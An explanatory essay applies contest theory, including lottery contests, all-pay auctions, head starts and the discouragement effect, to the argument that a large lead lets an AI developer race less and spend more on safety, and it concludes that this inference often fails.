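# Unequal contestants, the discouragement effect and the safety value of a large lead

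## Contests, effort and the different ways of being ahead

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which everyone spends resources trying to win and the losers do not get theirs back. Examples include lobbying, lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races and wars. The field grew out of work by the economists Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger in the 1960s and 1970s on what firms spend to win favours from governments, and it has since spread to sport, promotions at work and research funding. One of its best-known predictions, called the discouragement effect, is that when one competitor is much stronger than the other, both tend to try less hard than two equals would. The effect has recently come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some people hope that a developer far ahead of its rivals could be careful without losing its lead.

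Applying for a research grant is an everyday contest. Teams that lose get little or nothing for the weeks they spent on a proposal, though writing it can sharpen an idea. *Can't We Do Better?* (Schweiger, 2023) surveyed applicants for public energy-research money in Austria and found that a new proposal took about 50 working days to prepare. Most proposals failed, so applicants together spent about 300 person-days for every one that succeeded. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) treated such competitions as contests and found that the effort lost to proposal writing may be comparable to the entire scientific value of the research that the grants support, especially when only a few proposals can win.

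*Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) defines a contest as a game in which players spend resources they cannot recover, and a player's chance of success rises with its spending relative to everyone else's. Effort is whatever they spend, whether days, money or machine time. In an AI race, it means spending on speed rather than safety. How much effort is worth making depends on the stake, which is what a contestant gets by winning minus what it gets by losing. In the simplest models the loser gets nothing, so the stake is the value of the prize.

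### Two rules for picking the winner

Suppose that winning the grant is worth 100 days of work to each team, and that each knows this about the other. How many days a team should spend on its proposal depends on how effort affects the chance of winning, and most of the literature uses one of two rules for this.

Under the first rule, a team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one team spends 60 days and the other 40, the first wins with a probability of 60%. This is called the lottery contest because effort works like buying raffle tickets. It suits a grant panel whose judgement is noisy. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that the same formula can also describe contestants dividing a prize, in which case the first team gets 60% of it. Firms splitting a market are an example.

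Under the second rule, the team that puts in the most effort always wins. The first team gets the grant whether it spends 60 days against 40 or 41 against 40. This is an all-pay auction, in which everyone gives up what they bid and the top bidder takes the prize.

The lottery contest and the all-pay auction are both cases of a more general rule that Tullock introduced. Under this rule, a contestant's chance of winning is its effort raised to some power, divided by the sum of everybody's efforts raised to the same power. A power of 0 makes the outcome pure chance, whatever anyone spends, and a power of 1 gives the lottery contest. A power of 2 gives the first team in the 60-against-40 example a 69% chance. As the power grows without limit, the rule approaches the all-pay auction. The higher the power, the less the outcome depends on luck.

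An equilibrium, in the sense of the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. It need not be good for anyone. In the lottery contest the two teams are in equilibrium when each spends 25 days. A team that spends *a* days against a rival's *b* expects to gain

100 × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

Spending one more day adds 100 × *b* / (*a* + *b*)² to the team's expected winnings, so the team should keep going until that expression falls to 1, when the gain equals the day spent. With both teams at 25, it is 100 × 25 / 50² = 1. Against a rival that spends 25 days, a team expects to come out 25 days ahead if it also spends 25, about 23 ahead if it spends 35, and 22.5 ahead if it spends 15.

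Both teams would prefer to write one-day proposals, since each would keep its even odds and save 24 days. But if both did so, either team could raise its chance from a half to two thirds by working a second day, a gain worth almost 17 days. So neither would stop at one day, and together they spend half the value of the grant competing for it.

### Why nobody can settle on a number in the all-pay auction

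In the all-pay auction, two teams that plan the same fixed effort always have a reason to change it. If the prize is worth 100 days of work and both teams plan to spend 40 days, with a coin toss to break the tie, each expects 50 days' worth of winnings for 40 days of work, a gain of 10. By spending 41 days instead, either team could win outright and gain 59. The same reasoning rules out any other tie below 100. A tie at 100 also fails, because each team would work 100 days for an even chance of a prize worth 100, and would do better by not competing.

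Unequal efforts are not stable either. If one team works 41 days and the other 40, the second has wasted its 40 days and should either work 42 or give up. If it gives up, the first team could win with a single day of work instead of 41. But once the first team cuts back to one day, the second can win by working two.

An equilibrium requires each team's effort to be unpredictable. Suppose the prize is worth 100 days of work and each team picks its effort at random, with every level between 0 and 100 days equally likely. A team that spends 30 days against such a rival wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings are worth 30 days, the same as the effort it spent. Every other level in that range also gives an expected net gain of zero, including not applying at all, so neither team has a reason to change. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) showed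 that for two equal contestants this is the only equilibrium. The teams don't have to choose at random in a literal sense. It is enough that neither can foresee the other's exact effort, because a team that could would win by doing slightly more.

In the all-pay auction, each team spends 50 days on average, so together they spend 100, the whole value of the grant. In the lottery contest, each spends 25, because an extra day adds less to the chance of winning when the outcome depends partly on luck. These figures are the benchmark for two equal contestants who value the prize at 100.

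### Three ways of being ahead

The simplest way contestants can differ is that one wants the prize more. One team's jobs may depend on the grant, for example, while the other has money from elsewhere. If one contestant values the prize at 100, the other values it at 50, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1, the first is the favourite, the contestant with the better chance of winning in equilibrium, and the second is the underdog.

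A contestant can also be ahead because effort costs it less. An experienced grant writer may need one day where a beginner needs two. Baye and colleagues show that this kind of advantage leads to the same behaviour as valuing the prize more. Suppose both contestants value the prize at 100, but each unit of effort costs the underdog 2 instead of 1. The underdog's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning, minus 2 times its effort. Halving that payoff throughout does not change which choice is best, and it gives 50 times the chance of winning, minus the effort. The underdog therefore behaves like a contestant who values the prize at 50 and has the ordinary cost of effort. Corchón reaches the same conclusion for the lottery contest, where only the ratio of cost to value matters. The 100-against-50 example therefore covers both kinds of advantage, but it counts units of effort, and each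 unit costs the high-cost underdog twice as much as it does in the example.

Chowdhury and colleagues list another possibility, that each unit of the stronger side's effort counts for more with whoever decides the contest. This can usually be rewritten as a cost advantage, since a contestant whose days of work count double needs only half as many for the same effect.

A head start is a real departure. It is a fixed amount added to one contestant's score before anybody has made any effort, as when a funder gives a team credit for its record. Kirkegaard (2009), in *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests*, separates this additive bonus from a handicap, which takes a fixed percentage off a contestant's score. With a head start of 30 in the all-pay auction, the other team's first 30 days buy it nothing, since they only bring it level. If the head start is as large as the prize, catching up costs more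 than winning is worth, and the other team does not compete. (Chowdhury and colleagues, whose survey is about policies for evening up competitions, mostly keep the term for help given to the weaker side. An AI race calls for the wider sense, in which whoever is in front has the head start.)

Who works harder depends on the kind of advantage. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel, 2011) compared all-pay auctions in which the stronger players valued the prize more with ones in which everyone valued it equally but the stronger players had larger head starts. The stronger players won more often in both. They spent more than their weaker rivals when they valued the prize more, but less when they had larger head starts. Intuitively, a contestant who values the prize more has more reason to spend, while a head start adds to a contestant's score without any spending.

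In AI, compute (the chips and machine time used to train and run models) is mainly a cost advantage. A training run that ties up a tenth of one developer's chips may tie up half of its rival's, so the first developer gives up less to make the same step forward. Having a model some months ahead is a head start, because the rival needs several months of work to draw level. Siegel gives a similar example of firms that begin a research race with more advanced technology than others. Real leads are usually a mixture. For instance, if the more advanced model is useful for research, being ahead also makes the next step easier, so the head start becomes partly a cost advantage. Which kind of lead a developer has may affect whether it relaxes.

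### From discouragement to safety

The discouragement effect is the fall in effort that follows when contestants become more unequal. The usual explanation is that the underdog sees it will probably lose, so it gains less from each unit of effort than before and cuts back. The favourite then faces a weaker challenge and can also cut back and still probably win.

The effect of inequality on total effort depends on how the inequality came about. If two contestants both value the prize at 100 and one's value drops to 50, total effort falls under both rules. If both value it at 50 and one's value rises to 100, the resulting contest is the same, but total effort in the lottery contest has risen, because one contestant now values the prize more. Chowdhury and colleagues report a general version of this point from Mikhail Drugov and Dmitry Ryvkin, and describe the findings on whether inequality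 weakens competition as mixed.

The effect of a head start also depends on whose effort one counts. Seel and Wasser (2014) studied an all-pay auction between two players who were equal beforehand, each knowing its own value for the prize but not the other's. Any head start for one of them lowered expected total effort, but a head start of the right size raised the expected highest effort. This matters in an AI race because the most advanced systems come from whoever pushes hardest, so total effort could drop while those systems arrived sooner.

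Most of this literature is written from the point of view of an organiser who wants more effort, such as a league that wants close matches or an employer that wants hard-working staff. For these organisers discouragement is a problem, and handicaps are one remedy. People who worry about AI would instead like developers to race less, and there is no organiser to set the rules, so the discouragement effect may be useful.

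The argument that a large lead is good for safety, which recurs in the 2026 debate on slowing AI, has two steps. First, a wide gap between the leader and the laggard lowers the effort that goes into racing. Second, the leader puts the effort it saves into safety.

The second step does not follow from the first. In both contests described above, a contestant chooses only its effort and keeps whatever it does not spend. A team that can win its grant with 20 fewer days of writing may put those days into research, another application or a holiday. Similarly, an AI developer with a comfortable lead could test its models more thoroughly, but it could equally pay its shareholders, build a different product or save its chips for a later race. Having more left over does not make safety work more worthwhile either, and a developer with plenty of money would already have paid for whatever safety work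 it thought worth the price. The saving changes its choice only if racing and safety work both need something scarce, such as chips, skilled staff or time before a release, so that racing had been crowding safety out. Even then, the leader has to want the safety work more than the other things it could do with those resources.

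## Discouragement when the highest effort wins for certain

Suppose the two grant-writing teams meet in an all-pay auction again, but winning is now worth 100 days of work to one team and only 50 to the other. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, solved this kind of contest with lobbyists in mind. Luck plays no part, so any fall in effort comes only from the difference in how much the teams value winning.

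### When one side wants the prize more

The underdog will never work more than 50 days, because even a certain win would not be worth the effort. The favourite can therefore work slightly more than 50 days, win for certain and come out about 50 days ahead. In equilibrium, the favourite must do at least that well.

This limits how often the underdog can compete. The favourite must expect to gain at least 50 from every level of effort it sometimes chooses, including the lowest. A gain of 50 from a prize worth 100 requires winning at least half the time, so the underdog's effort must fall below the favourite's lowest at least half the time. Efforts that low never win, so the only sensible one is zero. The underdog therefore stays out at least half the time, and because it is willing to stay out, it cannot expect to gain anything by competing.

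Each team's plan must leave the other with nothing to gain by changing its own. If the underdog breaks even at every level of effort, working *x* days must give it a chance of winning of *x*/50. This happens when the favourite's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50 days. The favourite must gain 50 at every level of effort in that range, so working *x* days must give it a chance of (50 + *x*)/100. This happens when the underdog stays out half the time and otherwise also picks evenly between 0 and 50. For instance, a favourite that works 10 days wins whenever the underdog stays out and a fifth of the time when it doesn't, which gives it a 60% chance overall. That chance is worth 60 days, so after subtracting the 10 days worked, the favourite gains 50. At 40 days it wins 90% of the time and again gains 50.

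Baye and colleagues give the general solution, which is the only equilibrium. If the favourite values the prize at *v*₁ and the underdog at *v*₂, the favourite spreads its effort evenly between 0 and *v*₂. The underdog stays out with probability 1 − *v*₂/*v*₁ and otherwise does the same. Their average efforts are therefore

favourite: *v*₂/2, underdog: *v*₂²/(2*v*₁),

and their expected gains are *v*₁ − *v*₂ and 0. In the example the favourite works 25 days on average and the underdog 12.5, while two teams that both valued the grant at 100 would each work 50. Total effort has dropped from 100 days to 37.5, and the favourite wins three times out of four.

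The favourite's average effort depends only on the underdog's value for the prize. If both teams value the grant at 50, each works 25 days on average. If one team's value then rises to 100, that team still averages 25 days, while the other cuts back to 12.5. If it rises to 1,000, the favourite still averages 25 days, while the underdog doesn't compete 95% of the time and averages little more than one day. The favourite's effort has to be just high enough, on average, for the underdog to break even, and the underdog's break-even point depends on its own stake. A favourite that values the prize more wins more often because the underdog competes less often.

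The usual story, in which the underdog gives up and the favourite then relaxes, holds here only if the gap opened because the underdog got weaker. If the favourite got stronger instead, it doesn't relax.

For AI developers, the distinction is easiest to see with costs. Take two developers who value winning at 100 and pay 1 for each unit of progress. If chips become twice as expensive for one of them, the other's average progress falls from 50 units to 25, so the race slows on both sides. If chips instead become half as expensive for one of them, that developer still makes 50 units of progress on average. It now pays 25 for them instead of 50, and its rival's progress falls to 25. The stronger developer has money to spare in both cases, but only in the first does it slow down. (A developer whose costs have doubled does not spend less than its stronger rival, by the way. It averages 12.5 units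 at a price of 2, which comes to the same 25.)

Extra rivals change little. If a third contestant values the prize less than the underdog does, it never competes, because the top two already compete too hard for it to gain by joining. Hillman and Riley used this to explain why few groups lobby actively and why they spend so little relative to what is at stake. When two or more underdogs value the prize equally, Baye and colleagues found many equilibria, and total effort is highest in those where only one underdog competes. With a favourite at 100 and two underdogs at 50, that maximum is again 37.5. Total effort drops to about 36 if both underdogs compete in the same way, and adding equally weak underdogs does not make the favourite work harder.

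### When one side starts ahead

Now both sides value the prize at 100 and have equal costs, but one has a head start of 50. *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights* (Konrad, 2002) solves a contest of this kind between an incumbent, such as a ruler or a manager, and a challenger. The laggard will never spend more than 100, so the leader never needs to spend more than 50. By spending 50, the leader can guarantee a win and a net gain of 50. The laggard can again expect no net gain.

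The laggard's options differ because its first 50 units of effort only bring it level, so it either stays out or puts in at least 50. The leader gains 50 at every level of effort it uses only if the laggard stays out half the time and otherwise chooses its effort uniformly at random between 50 and 100. The laggard breaks even only if an effort just above 50 wins half the time, and such an effort beats only a leader who has put in nothing. So the leader puts in nothing half the time and otherwise chooses its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 50.

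The leader's average effort is then 12.5 and the laggard's is 37.5. Writing *V* for the prize and *h* for the head start, the averages are

leader: (*V* − *h*)²/(2*V*), laggard: (*V*² − *h*²)/(2*V*),

which add up to *V* − *h*, the total that Siegel derives for two players. Each unit of head start removes one unit of effort from the race. With a prize of 100, the numbers are as follows.

| Head start | Leader's average effort | Laggard's average effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning |
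|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 40.5 | 49.5 | 90 | 50.5% |
| 25 | 28.1 | 46.9 | 75 | 53.1% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 50 | 62.5% |
| 75 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 25 | 78.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The laggard exerts more effort than the leader because it has to make up the leader's lead. Both sides compete equally often, half the time in the example. When the laggard competes, it exerts 50 units of effort to draw level and an average of 25 more to get past the leader. When the leader competes, it exerts only an average of 25, so the effort of drawing level accounts for the whole difference.

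A small head start hardly discourages the laggard. With a head start of 10, the laggard cuts its average effort by half a unit, while the leader cuts its own by 9.5. The leader's chance of winning rises only from 50% to 50.5%, so it benefits almost entirely by saving effort. The laggard cuts back much only when the head start is a large part of the prize. The pattern is nearly the reverse when a favourite comes to want the prize more, because then only the underdog cuts its effort.

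A head start is the case that gives some hope that a developer with a lead will slow down. But the leader risks losing when it does nothing. With a head start of 50, it does nothing half the time, and the laggard overtakes it in half of those cases. The leader accepts this risk because the effort it saves is worth as much as the wins it gives up. A government or company that regarded losing as a catastrophe would have a larger stake, and the same head start would be a smaller fraction of that stake.

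The effect on the frontier, meaning the better of the two systems, is larger than the effect on total effort. Suppose each unit of effort adds a unit of capability. If two developers start level, the best system ends, on average, about 67 units beyond their starting point. If one starts 50 units behind, the best system ends only about 21 units beyond the leader's starting point, because much of the laggard's effort goes into catching up. This comparison applies when the lead opened because something held the laggard back. If the lead came from a lucky breakthrough worth 50 units, the right comparison is with the same race without the breakthrough. The best system then ends about 71 units beyond the original starting point, compared with 67 without the breakthrough. The breakthrough saves the developers much effort without making the best system less advanced.

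In both examples the stronger contestant expects to gain 50. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel 2009) gives a general formula that covers both. A contestant's expected gain is the value of the prize minus the cost of matching the highest score its strongest losing rival would be willing to reach, or zero if that is negative. A favourite who values the prize at 100 needs 50 of effort to match a rival whose limit is 50. A leader with a head start of 50 also needs 50 of effort to match a rival whose limit is 100. Yet the favourite puts in 25 on average and the leader 12.5. So a developer's expected gain from its position is a poor guide to how hard it will race.

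### How large a lead ends the race

With a head start as large as the prize, the laggard stays out, so the leader has no reason to spend anything either. Whether a lead deters rivals therefore depends on its size relative to the prize, which the leader can sometimes influence. Konrad is mainly interested in rulers who can invest in their country but might lose power afterwards. Investment makes the country richer and therefore more worth seizing. A ruler whose head start is large enough to deter rivals from taking a poor country, but too small for a rich one, may do best to stop investing before a challenge becomes worthwhile. Konrad offers this as part of the reason why some dictators who held office for decades built so little. An AI developer with a comfortable lead may not control the size of the prize, and if the prize keeps growing, the same lead can stop deterring rivals.

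Konrad's solution also covers leads that combine a head start with cheaper effort, which is probably the usual case in AI. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides and the leader needs only half as much money as the laggard to make the same progress. The leader's head start equals the progress it could make by spending 25, so the laggard would have to spend 50 to draw level. The laggard stays out three quarters of the time and spends 18.75 on average, while the leader spends 6.25. Together they spend 25, compared with 50 when costs were equal and the laggard also needed 50 to draw level.

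The lead that ends the race is smaller too. With equal costs, the leader would have to be 100 ahead, but when its costs are half the laggard's, 50 is enough, because that much progress would cost the laggard 100. If a better model makes research cheaper for whoever has it, a lead that looks too short in months might still be long enough to discourage rivals. But a laggard that can copy published methods can catch up for less than the leader paid, so the effective head start is smaller than the gap in capability suggests.

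### Which teams enter a race for AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, use a contest model to ask who would take part in such a race. They call it an all-pay contest, but a team's effort only improves its odds, so the highest effort does not win for certain, and there is a chance that nobody succeeds.

A team that puts in *x* units of effort while its rival puts in *y* wins with probability *a* × *x*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the highest chance of success the team's technology allows and *b* is the difficulty of the research for that team. Each unit of effort costs the team *c*. Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team maximises its chance of winning rather than its profit, so long as it expects to break even. They find that only the team with the highest *a*/*c* − *b*, which they call the competition coefficient, takes part. Teams that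 tie for the highest value can all take part.

To see why, suppose the prize is worth 100, so the coefficient is 100*a*/*c* − *b*, and both teams have *a* = 1 and *b* = 10. Each unit of effort costs the stronger team 1 and the weaker team 2. A team that only has to break even keeps spending until it does, so the stronger team spends 90 for a 90% chance of winning. If the weaker team then spent one unit, it would pay 2 for a chance of slightly under 1%, which is worth less than 1, so it stays out. It would stay out even if its cost were 1.01, because the stronger team's effort makes entry unprofitable for any team with higher costs. In the all-pay auction, a rival at a 1% disadvantage would compete about 99% of the time.

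This is the most extreme form of discouragement, yet it does not reduce total spending. If the two teams were exactly equal, they would spend 90 between them. When one is weaker, it drops out and the other spends the 90 alone.

The result depends on the stronger team's goal. Naudé and Dimitri also solve the case in which it maximises profit while the weaker team still wants the best chance of winning. With the same numbers, the stronger team spends 25 and the weaker one enters and spends 15, so total effort falls from 90 to 40. The leader races much less but leaves room for a second team. In this example, the weaker team would stay out only if its costs were more than three times the leader's. In this model, then, a lead can both keep the rival out and make the leader race less only if the rival is very weak.

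Naudé and Dimitri conclude that an AGI race is unlikely ever to have very many teams. They note that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning, and they put the number of serious contenders at about half a dozen. They consider this good news because an earlier model of an AI race found that more competitors meant more danger. But their result predicts either a single team or several that are exactly tied, and half a dozen firms with different chips, staff and methods are very unlikely to be tied. It seems more plausible that some of those firms are competing for profit or for prizes short of AGI.

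The paper does consider a lesser prize, such as the commercial value of a system that falls short of AGI, and finds that adding one increases spending. A consolation prize would normally lower the stake by making losing easier to bear, but in the model a team's chance of getting the lesser prize also rises with its effort, so the prize is an additional reward for racing.

A smaller prize does reduce effort in this model. To reward developers for building something safe, Naudé and Dimitri propose taxing the winner at a rate that rises with how unfriendly its AGI turns out to be. In the example above, a tax of 50% would cut the stronger team's spending from 90 to 40, and at 90% or more the team would not take part. But teams in the model choose only how much to spend, not how friendly their AGI will be, so the tax can slow them down but cannot lead them to be more careful.

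## Discouragement when effort only improves the odds

In most research, the team that spends the most is not certain to win. In a lottery contest, where a team's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, even a weak team can win, so it always puts in some effort. Inequality still discourages effort, but less than in the all-pay auction.

Suppose again that winning the grant is worth 100 days of work to the favourite and 50 to the underdog. Each team keeps working until one more day adds exactly one day's worth of expected winnings. If the favourite works *x*₁ days and the underdog *x*₂, that happens when

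*v*₁*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1 and *v*₂*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *x*₁/*x*₂ = *v*₁/*v*₂, so a team that values the prize twice as much works twice as long. The efforts are therefore

favourite: *v*₁²*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂)², underdog: *v*₁*v*₂²/(*v*₁ + *v*₂)².

The favourite works 22.2 days and the underdog 11.1, and the favourite wins two times in three. Two teams that both valued the grant at 100 would work 25 days each, so total effort is a third lower in the unequal contest, at 33.3 days instead of 50.

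The favourite cuts back much less than the underdog. If the underdog works *b* days, the favourite's best reply is to work √(100*b*) − *b* days, which is 25 days against a rival that works 25, 24 against one that works 16, and 16 against one that works only 4. So the favourite eases off noticeably only when the underdog has nearly given up.

If the gap opens because one team comes to value the prize more, that team works harder. Two teams that value the grant at 50 work 12.5 days each. If one team's value rises to 100, it works 22.2 days and its rival works 11.1. If it rises to 1,000, the team works 45.4 days and its rival works 2.3. In the all-pay auction, the favourite would average 25 days whether its value was 100 or 1,000.

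### How luck softens the effect

Tullock's more general rule raises each effort to a power *r* before working out the shares, and a higher power makes the outcome depend less on luck. The favourite's chance of winning is *p* = *v*₁^*r*/(*v*₁^*r* + *v*₂^*r*). The favourite's effort is *r* × *v*₁ × *p*(1 − *p*), and the underdog's is *r* × *v*₂ × *p*(1 − *p*).

These formulas hold only if the underdog at least breaks even. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, proved the exact condition for rivals who value the prize equally but differ in how much their effort counts. If we measure each team's effort as a fraction of its prize value, their result also covers unequal values and requires *r* to be at most 1 + (*v*₂/*v*₁)^*r*. The limit is 2 for equal teams and about 1.38 when the values are 100 and 50. Above this limit, no pair of fixed efforts is stable, as in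 the all-pay auction.

The table compares two equal teams at 100 with the 100-against-50 contest. The all-pay figures are averages.

| Power *r* | Each of two equals | Favourite | Underdog | Fall in total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 27% |
| 1 (lottery) | 25 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33% |
| 1.38 | 34.5 | 27.7 | 13.8 | 40% |
| All-pay auction | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 62.5% |

When luck matters a lot, everyone spends less to begin with, and the favourite hardly reacts to a weaker rival.

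### Spending less and advancing faster

In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) distinguish a contestant's motivation (how much it values the prize) from its strength (how much its effort achieves). Suppose both teams value the grant at 100 but each day of the favourite's work counts as two. Under Häfner and Nöldeke's formula, the teams then each spend 22.2 days.

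Both teams cut back because effort has become less useful to each. If they still spent 25 days each, one more day would add only 0.89 days' worth to either team's expected winnings.

But the favourite's 22.2 days now count as 44.4, well above the 25 it would have achieved against an equal. In the next table, progress means effort multiplied by how much each unit of effort counts.

| Each unit of the favourite's effort counts as | Each side spends | Favourite's progress | Underdog's progress | Favourite's chance of winning |
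|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 82.6 | 8.3 | 91% |

A favourite whose effort counts ten times as much as its rival's puts in two thirds less effort than it would against an equal, but makes more than three times as much progress.

Cheaper compute buys an AI developer more progress per dollar, so the developer can spend less and still advance further. If chips halve in price for one of two equal developers, that developer spends 11% less and makes 78% more progress. If chips instead double in price for its rival, the first developer also spends 11% less, but it makes 11% less progress. The time available for safety work depends on how fast systems improve, so a drop in the leader's spending is not good evidence that the race has slowed.

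Spending is also a poor guide to who is ahead. In the lottery contest, the ratio of the two sides' spending equals the ratio of their stakes, regardless of their relative strength. A laggard that values the prize twice as much as the leader does spends twice as much. If each unit of the leader's effort counts double, the two have even odds, which Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues call balanced rent-seeking.

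### Why discouragement is not a general rule

In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, a 2020 working paper published in a journal in 2025, Drugov and Ryvkin argue that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation in contests where both sides choose their effort once. They divide the usual models into two groups, according to whether two equally strong contestants would work harder than two equally weak ones.

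When contestants differ in how much they value the prize or how burdensome they find effort, two strong equals work harder than a strong contestant and a weak one. But weakening one contestant makes the pair both less equal and weaker on average. Drugov and Ryvkin propose separating these effects by first moving both contestants to the new average and then spreading them apart. Suppose two contestants in a lottery contest each value the prize at 100, and one's value drops to 50. Moving both to 75 lowers total effort from 50 to 37.5, and spreading them to 100 and 50 lowers it to 33.3. Three quarters of the fall therefore comes from the lower average and one quarter from inequality. In the all-pay auction, which their analysis leaves out, the same two steps lower total effort from 100 to 75 and then to 37.5, so inequality accounts for 60% of the fall.

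The result also depends on how much the two teams value the prize when they start out equal. The 100-against-50 lottery contest produces the same total effort as two teams that both value the prize at 66.7. If both start at 60, and one rises to 100 while the other falls to 50, total effort rises from 30 to 33.3. If both start at 75, moving to 100 and 50 lowers total effort from 37.5 to 33.3. Drugov and Ryvkin show that for a wide class of such models, some ways of adding inequality lower total effort and others raise it.

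In the other group of models, only relative strength matters, so two strong equals work as hard as two weak ones. In one of them, the contest where one side's effort counts double, inequality always lowers effort. But Drugov and Ryvkin also give an example in which inequality raises effort. In their example, the stronger contestant's effort counts for more and the weaker one's for less, each further unit of effort is harder to supply than the one before, and every amount of luck within some range is equally likely. If two equals would put in 50 units each, a favourite whose effort counts 1.2 times as much puts in 60, and an underdog whose effort counts 1/1.2 times as much puts in 41.7. The total rises from 100 to 101.7, provided the range of luck is wide enough for the underdog to keep competing.

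The favourite works harder here because an extra unit of progress improves its odds by the same amount however far ahead it is, whereas in the lottery contest it improves them less as the gap widens. Drugov and Ryvkin find that as nearly equal contestants become less equal, their efforts typically move in opposite directions. They call the case in which both ease off a "knife-edge case". In another of their examples, total effort falls with inequality but the favourite still works harder.

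They object to treating discouragement as something that theory guarantees, but they don't deny that it happens. They note that the model that predicts it may be the one that fits real contests, or that discouragement may have psychological causes that standard models leave out.

### Uncertainty about who is stronger

In Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2019), *Simple Equilibria in General Contests*, effort combines with a skill level that neither contestant knows exactly in advance. Because both sides put in equal effort in equilibrium, a little more effort changes the result only when the two skill levels turn out almost the same. The more likely this is, the harder both sides work.

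A weaker rival can therefore make both sides work harder. In one example, the first contestant's skill is usually low and occasionally very high, averaging 0.75, while the second's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Lowering the second contestant's range to between 0.44 and 0.94 makes that contestant weaker on average, but its skill then matches its rival's more often. Both sides raise their effort by about 9%. In another example, the contestants have the same average skill, and widening one contestant's range without changing its average raises effort by about 13%.

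These examples depend on an unusual pattern of skill, but a similar effect appears when luck follows a bell curve and one side is well ahead. Suppose the leader is 2 units ahead and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. If the standard deviation of the difference in luck goes from 1 to 2, effort more than doubles, because an upset becomes realistic. If it goes from 2 to 4, effort falls by about a quarter, because luck now outweighs what either side does. Effort is highest when the standard deviation equals the gap.

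When effort only improves the odds of winning, a lead calms a race only if it is large compared with the uncertainty about the outcome. A developer six months ahead may not relax if it can't tell whether its lead is six months or two, or if a rival's new method might suddenly work. Better information about rivals would calm a race in which the leader is well ahead, but could intensify one that turns out to be close.

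### When a wider gap makes winning worth more

All of these examples keep the value of winning fixed as the gap changes. In *Contests for Perception*, Reichert (2025) studies an all-pay contest in which the prize is other people's opinion. Each of the two contestants has either high or low ability and knows the other's, while an observer sees only who won. The contestants care about how likely the observer thinks they are to have high ability.

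If high and low ability are almost the same, an observer learns almost nothing from who wins, so nobody tries hard. A wider gap makes the result more informative and winning therefore more valuable, which at first outweighs the usual discouragement. Suppose half of all contestants have high ability, a contestant gains 100 if the observer is certain that it has high ability, and a low-ability contestant faces a high-ability one. If the high-ability contestant is 1.2 times as productive as the other, total effort is 6.4 units. The total rises to 9.6 at a ratio of about 1.7, then falls to 7.4 at a ratio of 3.

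AI developers also compete partly for the good opinion of investors, customers and researchers, so part of what they gain by winning may work this way. The effect is weaker when there is also a large fixed prize, such as control of a market. It disappears if the observer is already sure how able the contestants are, because the observer then learns nothing new about them from the result.

### When the favourite eases off too

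In the lottery contest, and under Tullock's rule whenever fixed efforts are stable, the favourite's spending depends only on its stake, the power *r* and its chance of winning, *p*. For the same stake, it spends 4*p*(1 − *p*) times what it would spend against an equal. A modest advantage therefore frees up very little, since a favourite with a 60% chance spends only 4% less. One with a 75% chance spends 25% less, and one with a 90% chance spends 64% less.

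A higher stake can cancel the favourite's reduction in effort. If its stake doubles while its chance of winning rises to 75%, it puts in 50% more effort than it did as an equal. If it is ahead because its effort achieves more, it puts in less effort than it did as an equal but still advances further.

With a head start, the leader can slow down in both senses. Suppose both sides value the prize at 100, and the leader's head start counts as effort already made. In equilibrium both totals are 25, so a leader with a head start of 10 exerts 15 and the laggard still exerts 25. The leader has used its whole lead to save effort, and the odds are even again. If the lead came from a lucky breakthrough, the leader's system ends up as advanced as it would have been without the breakthrough.

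With a head start of 25, the leader makes no effort and the odds are still even. The laggard reduces its effort only when the head start is larger than that. With a head start of 50, the laggard spends 20.7 and the leader wins 71% of the time without any further effort. In the all-pay auction with the same head start, the leader spends 12.5 on average and the laggard 37.5.

A small head start reduces the leader's effort by the same amount when the stakes rise. If winning is worth 400 to both sides, two equal contestants spend 100 each, while a leader with a head start of 10 spends 90. The leader cuts its effort by 10%, compared with 40% when the prize was worth 100.

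## What changes when the favourite or the underdog commits first

In the contests described so far, each side chooses its effort without seeing what the other has done. In AI, one side often moves first and in public, as when a company announces a data centre years before it opens or a government publishes a limit on its own programme. Economists call such a move a commitment if the side that makes it cannot undo it and the rival sees it before choosing its own effort. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) found that a favourite able to commit puts in more effort than it would if both sides chose at once, while an underdog able to commit puts in less.

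### Why the two sides commit in opposite directions

Each side gains when its rival does less, but the favourite and the underdog react differently to each other's effort. In the lottery contest, a contestant's best reply rises with its rival's effort as long as the reply is larger than that effort, peaks when the two are equal, and falls once the rival's effort is larger.

In the example of the two grant-writing teams, the favourite values the grant at 100 days of work and the underdog at 50. When they choose at the same time, the favourite works 22.2 days and the underdog 11.1. If the underdog worked one day less, the favourite's best reply would fall by about half a day. If the favourite worked one day more, the underdog's best reply would fall by about a quarter of a day. So the favourite can get its rival to work less by working more, and the underdog can do so by working less.

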